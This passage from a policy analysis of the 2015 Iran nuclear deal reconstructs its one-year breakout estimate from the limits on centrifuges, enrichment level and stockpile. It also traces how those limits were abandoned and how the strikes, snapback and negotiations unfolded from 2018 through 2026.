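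The wording also left open whether heavy water that Iran had shipped abroad but not sold still counted towards the limit. Iran often stored its surplus in Oman while it looked for buyers. In early 2017 the Institute for Science and International Security counted 124.2 tonnes in Iran and 11 tonnes outside it, and argued that the total of 135.2 tonnes exceeded the limit. This reading fits Annex I, under which the excess will be "delivered to the international buyer", since water waiting in Oman had no buyer yet. But the main text bans accumulation "in Iran", and the IAEA counted only what was there. The IAEA's reading was reasonable, because heavy water in Oman could not have been used in an Iranian reactor without being shipped back, but the parties could have settled the point by adding one sentence to the deal.

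### Why the parties changed the design instead of setting quotas

If the deal had limited only uranium, the Arak reactor would have become more valuable to a government that wanted a bomb. Under the centrifuge cap, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and the reactor could have made enough plutonium for about one bomb in the same time. An unrestricted reactor would have given Iran the option of shifting its effort to plutonium, though it is uncertain whether Iran would have done so. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025) describes Iran's programme as uranium-based, and Iran would also have had to finish the reactor and build a reprocessing plant.

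The negotiators could close this option by redesigning the reactor because its civilian purpose did not require much plutonium. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that a small core using fuel enriched to 5 percent could run at 10 megawatts and supply as many neutrons for isotopes and research as the original 40-megawatt core. Iran could give up most of the plutonium and keep a reactor at least as useful for those purposes.

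No such solution existed for centrifuges, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the two sides had to bargain over numbers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal lengthened the breakout time for uranium and ended Iran's ability to produce and separate plutonium for at least 15 years. The plutonium claim is slightly overstated, because the new reactor would still have made about a kilogram a year.

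It also helped that Iran had not finished the reactor. Iran had no operating plant to shut down, and inspectors could check the new design as it was built. A quota on plutonium would have been much harder to police, because plutonium forms inside the fuel and inspectors would have had to estimate the amount from the reactor's operating record.

### From redesign to bombing

Iran seems to have kept to the new design even after it stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal in February 2021. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iran began testing the cooling circuits of the redesigned reactor, now called the Khondab reactor, in March 2021 and had made dummy fuel for the new core by 2023. In late 2024, Iran expected to begin commissioning the reactor in 2025 at the earliest and operating it in 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis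 of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024). But its heavy-water stock had already exceeded the deal's cap in late 2019, when it reached 131.5 tonnes.

Israel bombed the reactor on 19 June 2025. The Israeli military said it had aimed at the core seal, "a key component in plutonium production", according to FDD's *Israel Targets Arak Heavy Water Reactor and Weaponization Sites* (2025). The reactor was unfinished and held no nuclear material, so the IAEA expected no radiological consequences. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* concluded from satellite images and other reports that the attack had probably destroyed the reactor. According to the IAEA, the June strikes also damaged the heavy-water plant next door, which then stopped operating.

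Israel struck the heavy-water plant again on 27 March 2026, during a second US and Israeli campaign. The IAEA reported severe damage based on satellite images and said the plant was no longer operational. It is unclear whether Iran had restarted it between the two attacks.

Iran's stock of heavy water is also unknown. The IAEA last verified activity at the plant in February 2021 and says it cannot reconstruct the missing record. A senior UN official repeated this to the Security Council in July 2026, according to Arab News' *IAEA has lost all knowledge on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026). Inspectors last visited the reactor on 14 May 2025. By 13 November 2026 Iran had not let them return to any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Security Council resolutions that the deal had replaced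 now require Iran to suspend all heavy-water and reprocessing work, but the IAEA cannot check whether it has.

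## How the limits together produced a one-year breakout time

American officials judged the limits on machines, enrichment level and stockpile by a single measure, Iran's breakout time. US negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an explainer by a former US nuclear security official.

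One practical reason for choosing a year was the time needed to respond to a violation. A Council on Foreign Relations working paper put the preparation time for a decisive American military response at between two weeks and several months. Economic pressure with a credible chance of changing Iran's behaviour would take half a year or more to organise. If detecting a concealed violation took three months, as Heinonen estimated, a one-year breakout time would leave enough time to organise economic pressure, but a six-month one would leave time for little except military action.

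The one-year breakout time also had a political use. Gary Samore, Obama's former arms control coordinator, said the negotiators needed a one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". He is quoted in a critical essay that the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) published before the talks ended.

### The calculation

The US government did not publish its full model. During the talks, Heinonen wrote in his Washington Institute fact sheet that it was important to know which parameters the government had used. The calculation below independently reconstructs the breakout estimate from the deal's published limits, using the formulas and IR-1 output figures from earlier sections.

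1. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent. Making it from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3 percent, takes 27.8 × 193, or about 5,360 SWU (5,400 in round numbers).
2. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent. Each kilogram of that uranium took 4.65 SWU to make, so the stock saves about 940 SWU.
3. That leaves 5,360 − 940 = 4,420 SWU.
4. The 5,060 IR-1s, at 0.9 SWU a year each, supply 4,554 SWU a year.
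5. The breakout time is 4,420 / 4,554 of a year, or 11.6 months.

At 1 SWU per machine, the answer is 10.5 months.

Iran would spend most of that time making more low-enriched uranium. It would need about 1,240 kg of gas at 3.67 percent to produce one significant quantity, and it could keep only 300 kg. Making the other 940 kg would take the permitted machines 7.8 months, and enriching the whole amount to 90 percent would take another 3.8. Strategic Simplicity finds a similar pattern in a model where Iran also installs two new cascades a month. In that model, Iran has enough low-enriched uranium after seven months and needs just under two more to finish enriching it. Rearranging the cascades brings the total closer to a year.

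### Removing one limit at a time

The next table keeps the same method but drops some of the limits.

| What Iran has | Work left (SWU) | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All limits in force | 4,420 | 4,554 | 11.6 months |
| 9,000 IR-1s running, other limits in force | 4,420 | 8,100 | 6.5 months |
| At least 1,240 kg of low-enriched gas, other limits in force | 1,460 | 4,554 | 3.8 months |
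| 5,060 IR-6s instead of IR-1s, other limits in force | 4,420 | 26,300 | 2 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 20 percent, other limits in force | 430 | 4,554 | 1.1 months |
| 9,000 IR-1s running and a large low-enriched stock | 1,460 | 8,100 | 2.2 months |
| 18,000 IR-1s running and a large low-enriched stock | 1,460 | 16,200 | 1.1 months |

The last two rows describe Iran before the deal, first without its idle IR-1s and then with them. Neither row includes the time needed to rearrange cascades, and adding it would bring the final row closer to the two-month estimate that US Secretary of State John Kerry gave Congress.

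The one-year breakout time depended on several limits together. The cut in the number of centrifuges, which dominated the public debate, mattered less than the stockpile cap or the restriction to IR-1s. *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) also calls the limits on kinds of centrifuge more important than the limit on numbers.

For the row on 20 percent uranium, the permitted centrifuges would have needed about 20 months to fill a 300 kg stock, so Iran could not have quickly exploited the lack of an enrichment limit. But the work would have been legal, and Iran could then have completed a breakout in about a month.

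### How firm the year was

The 11.6 months moves with assumptions that nobody could settle in advance. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| IR-1 output of 0.66 SWU a year, Iran's figure | 15.9 months |
| IR-1 output of 1.3 SWU a year, Heinonen and Henderson's figure | 8.1 months |
| The 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow also enrich uranium | 9.7 months |
| Tails of 0.4 percent, which saves work but uses more uranium | 10.4 months |
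| Two weeks to reconnect the cascades | 12.1 months |
| Stored IR-1s return at two cascades a month | About 9 months |
| The 1,000 stored IR-2ms return over three months | About 7 months |

Estimates of the time needed to reconnect the cascades varied the most. An Iranian study estimated six months or more, while Iranian nuclear officials had said that one kind of reconnection would take about a day. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, estimated that the whole changeover would take weeks. Glaser and colleagues allowed two weeks, which is consistent with that estimate.

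Most of the changes shorten the time, but they don't by themselves show that the official figure was too long. The simple method also underestimates the time, because it assumes that cascades waste no separative work. Iran's did waste some, and the main technical dispute was over how much.

### Trading machines for uranium

Low-enriched uranium is the product of separative work that Iran has already done, so a larger stockpile lets it reach the same breakout time with fewer centrifuges. A kilogram of gas at 3.67 percent takes about 3.1 SWU to produce, which is a year's output from three and a half IR-1s. An extra 100 kg of gas was therefore equivalent to about 350 machines running for a year. The table gives the combinations of stockpile and machines that produce a breakout time of exactly 12 months, at 0.9 SWU per machine per year.

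| Low-enriched gas Iran keeps | IR-1s it can run |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| 300 kg | 4,900 |
| 500 kg | 4,200 |
| 1,000 kg | 2,500 |
| 1,240 kg or more | 1,600 |

Once Iran has about 1,240 kg of enriched uranium, it has enough feed for one bomb, and more uranium saves little further work. Even if Iran kept no enriched uranium, the roughly 10,000 centrifuges it wanted to run would have needed only about seven months to break out from natural uranium, short of the one-year goal. The United States therefore needed Iran to cut centrifuges whatever the stockpile limit, but a tight limit let it accept more of them.

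The American offers roughly follow this table. Washington first proposed 1,500 centrifuges, according to FPRI, which is close to the table's figure for a deal that left Iran with a large stock. By late 2014 it would accept about 4,500, while Iran offered to come down to about 8,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Iran get closer to nuclear deal* (2015) adds that Washington wanted fewer than 4,500 if Iran switched to advanced models, so it was also accounting for output per machine. Ordinary bargaining may explain part of the match, since offers tend to move towards each other anyway.

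In February 2015 diplomats described the exchange more openly. The Associated Press reported that Iran would keep most of its centrifuges running at lower output and, in return, ship out most of its enriched uranium, and that the amount of uranium gas it could store would depend on how many centrifuges it kept. PBS later cited officials who spoke of 6,500 centrifuges as a possible compromise.

Defense One compares the variables to sliders. A negotiator who moves one up can keep the breakout time the same by moving another down. Wendy Sherman, the lead US negotiator, told students at Harvard Law School that agreeing on the technical issues "was a Rubik's cube". An Israeli official made the same comparison in International Crisis Group's *Iran and the P5+1* (2014), saying that any one component "doesn't mean much in and of itself".

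The trade could also produce very different deals. The International Crisis Group, which thought breakout time was a poor basis for negotiation, proposed capping enrichment capacity at 6,400 SWU a year and having Iran turn all its enriched uranium into fuel rods. By the method above, that gives a breakout time of about ten months, close to what the negotiators achieved with fewer machines and a small stock.

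Two deals with the same breakout time are not necessarily equally safe. FPRI objected that a deal allowing many centrifuges but little uranium would depend on Iran continuing to give up uranium. Iran could fake a fault at its conversion plant or delay a shipment, and its stockpile would grow while other governments argued about the cause. To break a cap on centrifuges, Iran would have to install new ones, which is harder to explain away.

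The objection is sound and applies in part to the final deal. If the 5,060 machines had run at full capacity and Iran had kept everything they made, breakout time would have fallen by a month for every month that passed. The machines would have taken 7.8 months to build up enough feed for one bomb, compared with 4.4 months for 9,000 machines, so the lower number gave other governments more time to stop accepting Iran's excuses.

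Another rejected option was to leave the machines in place but disable them. The Wisconsin Project's *President Obama Rules Out Extension in Nuclear Talks* quotes David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, who said there was "no practical experience in disabling centrifuge plants" and that restoring them might take less time than estimated. The Wisconsin Project concluded that the proposal would miss the one-year target if Iran could restore the plants in under six months. The only precedent was in North Korea, which according to FPRI reversed many of the steps faster than expected. The final deal moved most of the machines into storage, so Iran would have to reinstall them as well as reconnect them.

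### Disputes over the estimate

Analysts who assumed nearly the same limits calculated quite different breakout times. Heinonen calculated that 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched gas would give Iran a breakout time of seven to eight months. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that 6,000 IR-1s and the same 500 kg would give a year. The extra 500 centrifuges explain less than a month of the difference.

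The rest probably comes from the way each side treated the cascades. Heinonen's figures match the simple method, which gives 7.8 months for his case. That method assumes an ideal cascade, which loses no separative work because it never mixes gas at different enrichment levels. Albright and Burkhard explain that the institute had spent several years simulating Iran's actual cascades with engineers at the University of Virginia. Those cascades were small and built for low-enriched uranium. The simulations assumed Iran would enrich in several steps, and the institute's estimates allowed for centrifuges breaking. Albright and Burkhard concluded that ideal-cascade calculations seriously underestimate the time Iran would need.

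The institute later turned the results into a calculator. For January 2016, when the deal took effect, it gives a breakout time of 12.4 months, even if Iran reinstalls stored IR-1s at two cascades a month. The simple method gives about nine months in that case. For the period before the deal, the calculator gives 2.2 months. Both of the calculator's results agree with the US government's figures, although the institute often criticised the deal.

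The twelve-month estimate depends on leaving out the stored IR-2m centrifuges. Including them would cut the breakout time to seven or eight months. Albright and Burkhard write that senior US Energy Department officials, and later French officials, privately acknowledged the omission, but that advocates of the deal did not welcome public discussion of it.

In the Brookings commentary defending the official figure, Richard Nephew pointed out that inspectors could hardly miss Iran installing 13,000 stored IR-1s. This is a good answer to the charge that Iran could cheat unnoticed, but detection wouldn't lengthen the breakout time, because the breakout would already have begun when inspectors saw the first machines leave storage.

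An estimate of a credible worst case should include the IR-2ms, because they were the most productive machines Iran had in quantity and only about 1,000 needed reinstalling. A fairer estimate of breakout time under the deal would have been seven to twelve months, with twelve months being the time if Iran used only its oldest model.

Nephew also answered critics who said that a bomb could need less than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. He argued that a state risking war for its first weapon would want to be sure it worked, so it would be unlikely to use less material. He added that a smaller bomb would not remove Iran's main bottleneck, which was making the low-enriched uranium. The calculation above supports his point about the bottleneck, since making the low-enriched uranium takes two-thirds of the time. But a smaller bomb would need less of it, which would shorten that stage too, so his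 argument depends mostly on Iran being cautious.

Iran's supporters had their own estimate. The Iranian study, which appeared on a quasi-official website, claimed that a breakout would take at least 18 months even before any deal. Albright and Stricker corrected it in stages:

- The study had raised the work needed from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency, although it had already reduced the output of each machine for the same reason. Without the double counting, 9,000 IR-1s would need 6.7 to 10.5 months.
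- It had ignored Iran's low-enriched uranium. Starting from that stock cuts the time to between 2.2 and 3.5 months.
- It had also ignored the idle IR-1s. Using them halves the time again, to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.
- Adding some weeks for rearranging the cascades gives roughly two to three months.

The institute had taken the opposite side in an earlier dispute. In 2011 the analyst Greg Jones estimated that Iran would need two months, while the institute held to six for the main Natanz plant. In *Greg Jones Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, Jones complained that the institute's criticism of his method was entirely qualitative. Later simulations quantified part of that argument.

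The International Crisis Group called breakout estimates "theoretical, unpredictable and plastic". The disputes over these estimates support that description when analysts don't disclose their assumptions. When analysts state which machines, stocks and losses they counted, most of the differences between their estimates can be traced to a few choices. The estimates are also more useful for comparing two deals than for predicting a date, because an error in the method affects both deals in roughly the same way.

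### What remained if one limit failed

Iran could not have completed a breakout at Natanz without breaking at least two of the limits. For the first 7.8 months it could have stayed below 3.67 percent using only its permitted centrifuges, but its stockpile would have passed the 300 kg cap almost immediately. For the last 3.8 months it would also have had to exceed the enrichment ceiling. Without the stockpile cap, Iran could legally have done two-thirds of the work, and its first violation would have come with less than four months left. Heinonen allowed about that long for detecting a concealed breach and bringing it to the IAEA's board.

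Inspectors also checked the two limits in different ways, measuring the stock mainly by weighing and sampling, and the enrichment level with instruments on the pipes. They could still have detected a rise to 20 percent if a scale was faulty, or several hundred extra kilograms of gas if a gamma-ray detector was blocked.

Smaller failures would have shortened the breakout time by weeks or months without removing the whole margin. The uranium in waste and residues that the Joint Commission did not count may have totaled 208 kg. If Iran could have recovered all of it, the breakout time would have dropped from 11.6 months to about nine. Adding the Fordow machines as well would have reduced it to about seven and a half.

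The overlap between the limits gave much less protection if one of them failed completely. With any one limit gone, the others would still have given warning and some delay, but breakout time would have fallen from one year to between one and six and a half months.

The limits had different end dates. After the cap on IR-1s expired, the longer-lasting limits on stockpile and enrichment level would have kept the breakout time in year 13 at about four months instead of about five weeks.

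### Errors in IR-1 output

All the estimates shared an assumption about how much an IR-1 could produce. The time added by the stockpile cap also depended on this assumption, because the cap added time only by forcing Iran to make the missing uranium again. That would have taken 7.8 months at 0.9 SWU per machine, but 5.4 months at 1.3 SWU. Better machines would therefore have shortened both the low-enriched stage and the final stage, and tightening the stockpile cap could have recovered only part of the lost time. Even with no stock, 5,060 machines at 1.3 SWU would have needed less than ten months.

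The United States could check this assumption without relying on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, it kept its own cascade of IR-1s to test the figures it used in breakout estimates. Years of IAEA data on Iran's machines gave similar values. An error large enough to halve the breakout time was therefore unlikely, although *Uranium*, the Belfer Center chapter, puts the observed output several times below the machine's theoretical maximum.

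### A covert plant

A hidden plant could have evaded all the limits on the number, model and location of centrifuges at once. Albright and Burkhard modelled a plant that had 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, about the size of Fordow's original design, and received low-enriched uranium from elsewhere. They estimated a breakout time of 3.1 months, with a range of 2.7 to 3.9 months.

Albright and Burkhard chose the IR-2m because Iran may have built more of them than it installed. Iran had installed six cascades at Natanz and by August 2013 had prepared space for twelve more, which would have made about 3,000 machines in all. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of the remaining 2,000 it built. Albright and Burkhard thought it illogical that Iran would have stopped making them while preparing the hall, but they were inferring this from the plant's layout and had no direct evidence of hidden machines.

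The stockpile cap would have slowed even this plant. By the simple method, 3,000 IR-2ms at 3.6 SWU would need 1.6 months with plenty of low-enriched uranium, but 4.9 months with only the permitted 300 kg and natural uranium. Real cascades would take longer in both cases. The ban on 20 percent uranium would have denied the plant an even better starting material. To avoid both limits, Iran would have had to obtain about six tonnes of natural uranium in secret, convert it into gas at another secret site, and then enrich it for about six months.

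According to Defense One, breakout using only secret sites would take much longer than breakout using everything Iran had. The enrichment itself would take longer, but that gives other governments no extra time if they don't know it has begun. The deal made the start easier to notice by tracking rotors and uranium and by including a right to request access to suspect sites. Albright and Stricker also argued that a large declared programme makes safeguards harder, including those against diversion of uranium to a hidden plant. The cuts at Natanz therefore helped somewhat against secret breakout, but could not rule it out.

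Experts disagreed about whether Iran could keep a new plant secret. Heinonen, in the Washington Institute fact sheet, listed several past surprises: the programmes in Iraq and Libya, Syria's reactor, North Korea's centrifuge plant, and the Soviet centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, agreed that a secret route would be safer for Iran than an open breakout. But he thought foreign intelligence had thoroughly penetrated Iran's programme, and that a new plant would take years to build and would very probably be discovered before it could start.

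Iran's record favours Samore, since the United States knew about Fordow years before it opened. But such a record omits any plant that nobody found, so it cannot show how often concealment works. The covert route remained the deal's largest uncertainty, and no change to the 5,060-centrifuge limit or the 300 kg stockpile limit would have resolved it.

### Several bombs, and intent

FPRI argued that the one-bomb threshold was meaningless in practice, because Iran would need to test one device to convince others that it worked and would then need at least one more to deter an attack. Allowing for failures, even enough material for three bombs might not be enough.

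This criticism of the measure was fair, but taking it into account makes the deal look better. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for about eleven bombs, by Albright and Burkhard's count, so with all its IR-1s running, each further bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium would have taken about a month. Under the deal, a second bomb's worth would have taken another 14 months on the permitted centrifuges. Reinstalling centrifuges would have shortened that considerably, but Iran would still have had to start again from natural uranium.

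FPRI also doubted that more time was useful. It argued that the United States or Israel could bomb the enrichment plants within a few weeks, and that Iran was unlikely to reconsider once it had started a breakout. If Iran's leaders expected an immediate attack, they might never start. But this argument assumes that the violation is already beyond dispute. Heinonen and Henderson expected that establishing almost any violation would take several months, because governments would have to accept the technical finding and then persuade others. With a very short breakout time, other governments might have to choose between attacking on ambiguous evidence and waiting too long.

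Because breakout time measures capacity and not intent, the Arms Control Association argued for combining the limits with efforts to change the incentives of Iran's leaders, including economic investment and talks on regional security. It also warned that treating the end of the breakout period as a deadline could help justify a military strike, which might persuade Iran to build a weapon.

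## What happened as the limits were abandoned, 2018 to 2026

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. Iran was keeping to the limits at the time, as the IAEA had repeatedly reported. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, notes that Trump's own director of national intelligence had publicly agreed three months earlier. According to Brookings' *Constraining Iran's Future Nuclear Capabilities*, the administration hoped that "maximum pressure" would force Iran into a new deal that set stricter nuclear limits and also covered its missiles and its activities in the region.

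Iran stayed within the uranium limits for another fourteen months. In May 2019 it announced that it would drop its commitments in stages unless the remaining parties made up for the lost trade. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Iran had no other real leverage, so it calibrated the early breaches to bring Washington back without provoking a war.

### The first five steps, July 2019 to January 2020

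Iran went through the limits roughly one at a time:

1. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA found about 205 kg of enriched uranium, just over the limit of 202.8 kg. By February 2020 the stock was about 1,020 kg.
2. A week after the first breach, Iran was enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.67.
3. In September 2019 it dropped the limits on centrifuge research. It began putting back the two cascades of 164 advanced machines (IR-2m and IR-4) that the deal had made it dismantle, and kept the uranium they enriched.
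4. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, where 1,044 IR-1s remained.
5. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges. This changed little at first, since Iran left the 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz as they were throughout 2020.

The table applies the simple method from the earlier one-year estimate, adding one step at a time. The last two rows cover 2021 and 2022, when Iran enriched to 20 and then 60 percent. They keep capacity at its late 2019 level, which shows the effect of the enrichment level alone but understates what Iran could do by then.

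| Limit Iran exceeded | Quantity | Work left for one bomb (SWU) | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 kg of gas | 4,420 | 4,554 | 11.6 months |
| Stockpile | About 1,020 kg of uranium by February 2020 | 1,460 | 4,554 | 3.8 months |
| Enrichment level | 4.5 percent | 1,280 | 4,554 | 3.4 months |
| Advanced centrifuges | 328 machines | 1,280 | 5,780 | 2.7 months |
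| Fordow | 1,044 IR-1s | 1,280 | 6,720 | 2.3 months |
| 20 percent uranium | 130 kg, by early 2022 | 430 | 6,720 | About 3 weeks |
| 60 percent uranium | 42 kg, by May 2022 | 110 | 6,720 | About 6 days |

The simple method again gives times that are somewhat too short, and published estimates for 2020 were three to six months. The order of the rows also affects how much each step seems to matter. For example, if Iran had added the two advanced cascades and kept to every other limit, breakout time would have fallen from 11.6 months to 9.2.

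Exceeding the stockpile cap still shortened the breakout time by far the most in the first year, removing nearly eight of the twelve months. Iran had roughly enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb in February 2020, seven and a half months after passing the cap, close to the predicted 7.8 months.

### 20 and 60 percent

Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in January 2021, weeks after the assassination of its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent. CSIS reports that Iran did this with a cascade of IR-6s at the above-ground pilot plant. Under the confidential plan for the deal's later years, Iran would not have run a full IR-6 cascade until mid-2027.

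No power reactor uses uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Iran presented the step largely as retaliation. Talks in Vienna on restoring the deal had just begun, and they failed the following year. By May 2022 Iran had about 43 kg of this uranium, enough for one bomb if enriched further.

Abandoning the limits shortened the time needed to make material for several bombs more than the time needed for one. Under the deal, the permitted centrifuges would have needed another 14 months to make enough material for a second bomb. Ford (2025), citing the Institute for Science and International Security, writes that by early 2024 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for seven bombs in one month and thirteen in five months. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time for one bomb at a week or two.

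The stockpile's size and enrichment level account for nearly all of the fall in breakout time. In the table, adding centrifuges shortened it by only about a month. But CSIS singles out the 60 percent enrichment and the wider use of advanced centrifuges as the steps from which Iran learned most, so their effects may last longest.

### Losing sight of the programme

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors kept access to the declared enrichment plants and could still measure the enriched uranium stockpile, but they could no longer track the production of rotors, bellows and centrifuges. IAEA cameras kept running for a while, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had the cameras removed.

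This step made later breakout estimates less reliable, because without the rotor records outsiders could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had in reserve. It did not change any estimate immediately. New cameras could not recover the missing records, so inspectors would have to accept Iran's account of what it had built since 2021 or work it out from purchases and factory records.

After the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Its last estimate, for 13 June, was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent, up from about 275 kg in February. That is enough for ten bombs at 42 kg each. The total stock at all enrichment levels was about 9,875 kg, nearly 49 times the deal's cap.

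### The strikes of 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and enrichment stopped. *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* reports that the strikes badly damaged or destroyed the enrichment capacity at Fordow and Natanz and killed nuclear scientists. According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), key materials and technologies survived.

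Iran had hoped to gain from being close to a bomb without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that the programme invited attack instead of deterring it, and that from 2024, as Iran's security worsened, the programme became something Iran had to protect. This fits the events of 2025, but it is harder to say whether a smaller programme would have been safer, because Israel had threatened to attack Iran's nuclear sites long before Iran reached 60 percent enrichment.

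After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the deal's "snapback" clause. Under this clause, any party could complain to the Security Council of serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no country could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. They came back on 28 September, though Iran, Russia and China do not accept that they are in force.

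The clause worked as written, but too late to restore any limit. By then little of the deal remained for Iran to return to, and American sanctions had already ended most of Iran's trade. The Europeans acted when they did because the clause was due to expire that October.

### War, a memorandum and stalled talks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while negotiations were under way. The new campaign did little to the nuclear programme, but it led Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. From then on, negotiators had to divide their attention between the strait and uranium. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated a memorandum, which the US and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

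The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026) has 14 paragraphs, two of them on the nuclear programme. Iran reaffirms that it will not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two sides are to agree on a mechanism for dealing with the enriched stock, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision, and to "discuss the issue of enrichment". Iran is to keep its programme at the "current status quo" until a final deal, due in 60 days unless both sides agree to extend the talks. The memorandum sets no numerical limits on centrifuges, enrichment level or stock.

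Acton thought it would probably fail because it did not define "status quo". In 2003 Iran promised three European governments that it would suspend "all uranium enrichment", but it kept making centrifuge parts and uranium gas, which the Europeans thought it had promised to stop. That agreement collapsed within a year. A second agreement failed because the Europeans took "objective guarantees" to mean the end of Iranian enrichment and Iran did not. The undefined "status quo" could cause a similar dispute if, for example, Iran dug out buried uranium and called it environmental clean-up.

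Nephew, the former US official who defended the 2015 breakout estimate, helped negotiate the 2013 interim agreement. *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (Nephew, 2026) compares that agreement with the memorandum. The memorandum was specific about sanctions relief but vague about Iran's obligations, and Washington then claimed that Iran had accepted full inspections, which the text did not mention. The 2013 agreement covered fewer subjects but spelled out what Iran would dilute and what inspectors would see. Nephew also writes that US authorities do not appear to know how many centrifuges Iran has left or where they are.

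The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. But positions on enrichment had moved. Trump, who had earlier demanded a permanent ban, told the New York Times in June that a 15-year suspension might be enough. Iran wanted a shorter suspension. In October Vice President JD Vance called for "meaningful" cuts. According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), it was unclear whether he was giving up on zero enrichment or describing a first step.

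The stock has been harder to settle. Washington apparently still wants the diluted material sent abroad, and Iran insists on keeping it. Diluting all 440.9 kg to the old 3.67 percent ceiling with 0.4 percent tails would leave about 8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Each bomb's worth would then need 1,460 more SWU instead of 110, but the stock would be about 40 times the 2015 cap. Dilution alone would leave Iran near the "large stock" cases of 2013. To restore the old margin, Iran would also have to export the diluted uranium, or else dilute the stock all the way to natural uranium.

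Under a draft reported at the end of October, Iran would either send its highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country or reduce its enrichment level, according to Ammon News' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). An independent body would verify each phase before the next began. A Qatari team was in Tehran at the time, trying to restore a ceasefire. By 21 November, the talks had stalled over the stockpile again, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

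Nobody outside Iran knows exactly what the two sides are bargaining over. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's chief, said in March that much of the 60 percent uranium was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. The tunnels may also hold an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In its report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contained nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned".

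The plant would have plainly violated the deal's single-site rule. It matters now because the 60 percent uranium needs so little further enrichment. A single cascade of 175 IR-6s, which Goldston rates at 912 SWU a year, could do the remaining 110 SWU for one bomb in about six weeks. It is unknown whether Iran has a working cascade there or can reach the uranium.

### What the 2015 limits would achieve now

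*Coming Up Short*, a rough calculation by Strategic Simplicity, estimates how much time would be gained if Iran agreed to return to the 2015 limits. The post is unsigned, but its author mentions writing *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* with Nate Swanson, so he is almost certainly Matthew Sharp. Sharp worked at the State Department from 2009 to 2025, partly at the US mission to the IAEA, according to *Early Warning* (2026) from MIT's Center for Nuclear Security Policy.

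The model has two stages. Iran first makes enough uranium at 3.67 percent, then enriches it to 90 percent. With tails of 1.5 percent in the second stage, 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent material and 1,000 SWU. Each kilogram of 3.67 percent material takes 4.7 SWU. Under the 2015 limits Iran starts with 300 kg, so the first stage needs:

700 kg × 4.7 = 3,290 SWU

Iran also starts with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and adds more every month. In 2015 the model has it installing two cascades of 170 IR-1s a month. In 2025 Iran installed about six cascades a month, with machines of about 6 SWU:

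6 × 170 × 6 = 6,120 SWU a year, added every month

If each month's machines start work the month after they are installed, Iran would do about 420 SWU in the first month, 930 in the second and 1,440 in the third, a total of about 2,780. The fourth month's capacity would supply the remaining 510 SWU in about a week. The second stage takes a little under two months on newly installed machines, which Iran can pipe for high enrichment from the start.

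| Starting point | Installed each month | To 3.67 percent | To 90 percent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 limits, 2015 machines | 340 SWU a year | 7 months | Just under 2 months | 9 months, nearer 12 with re-piping |
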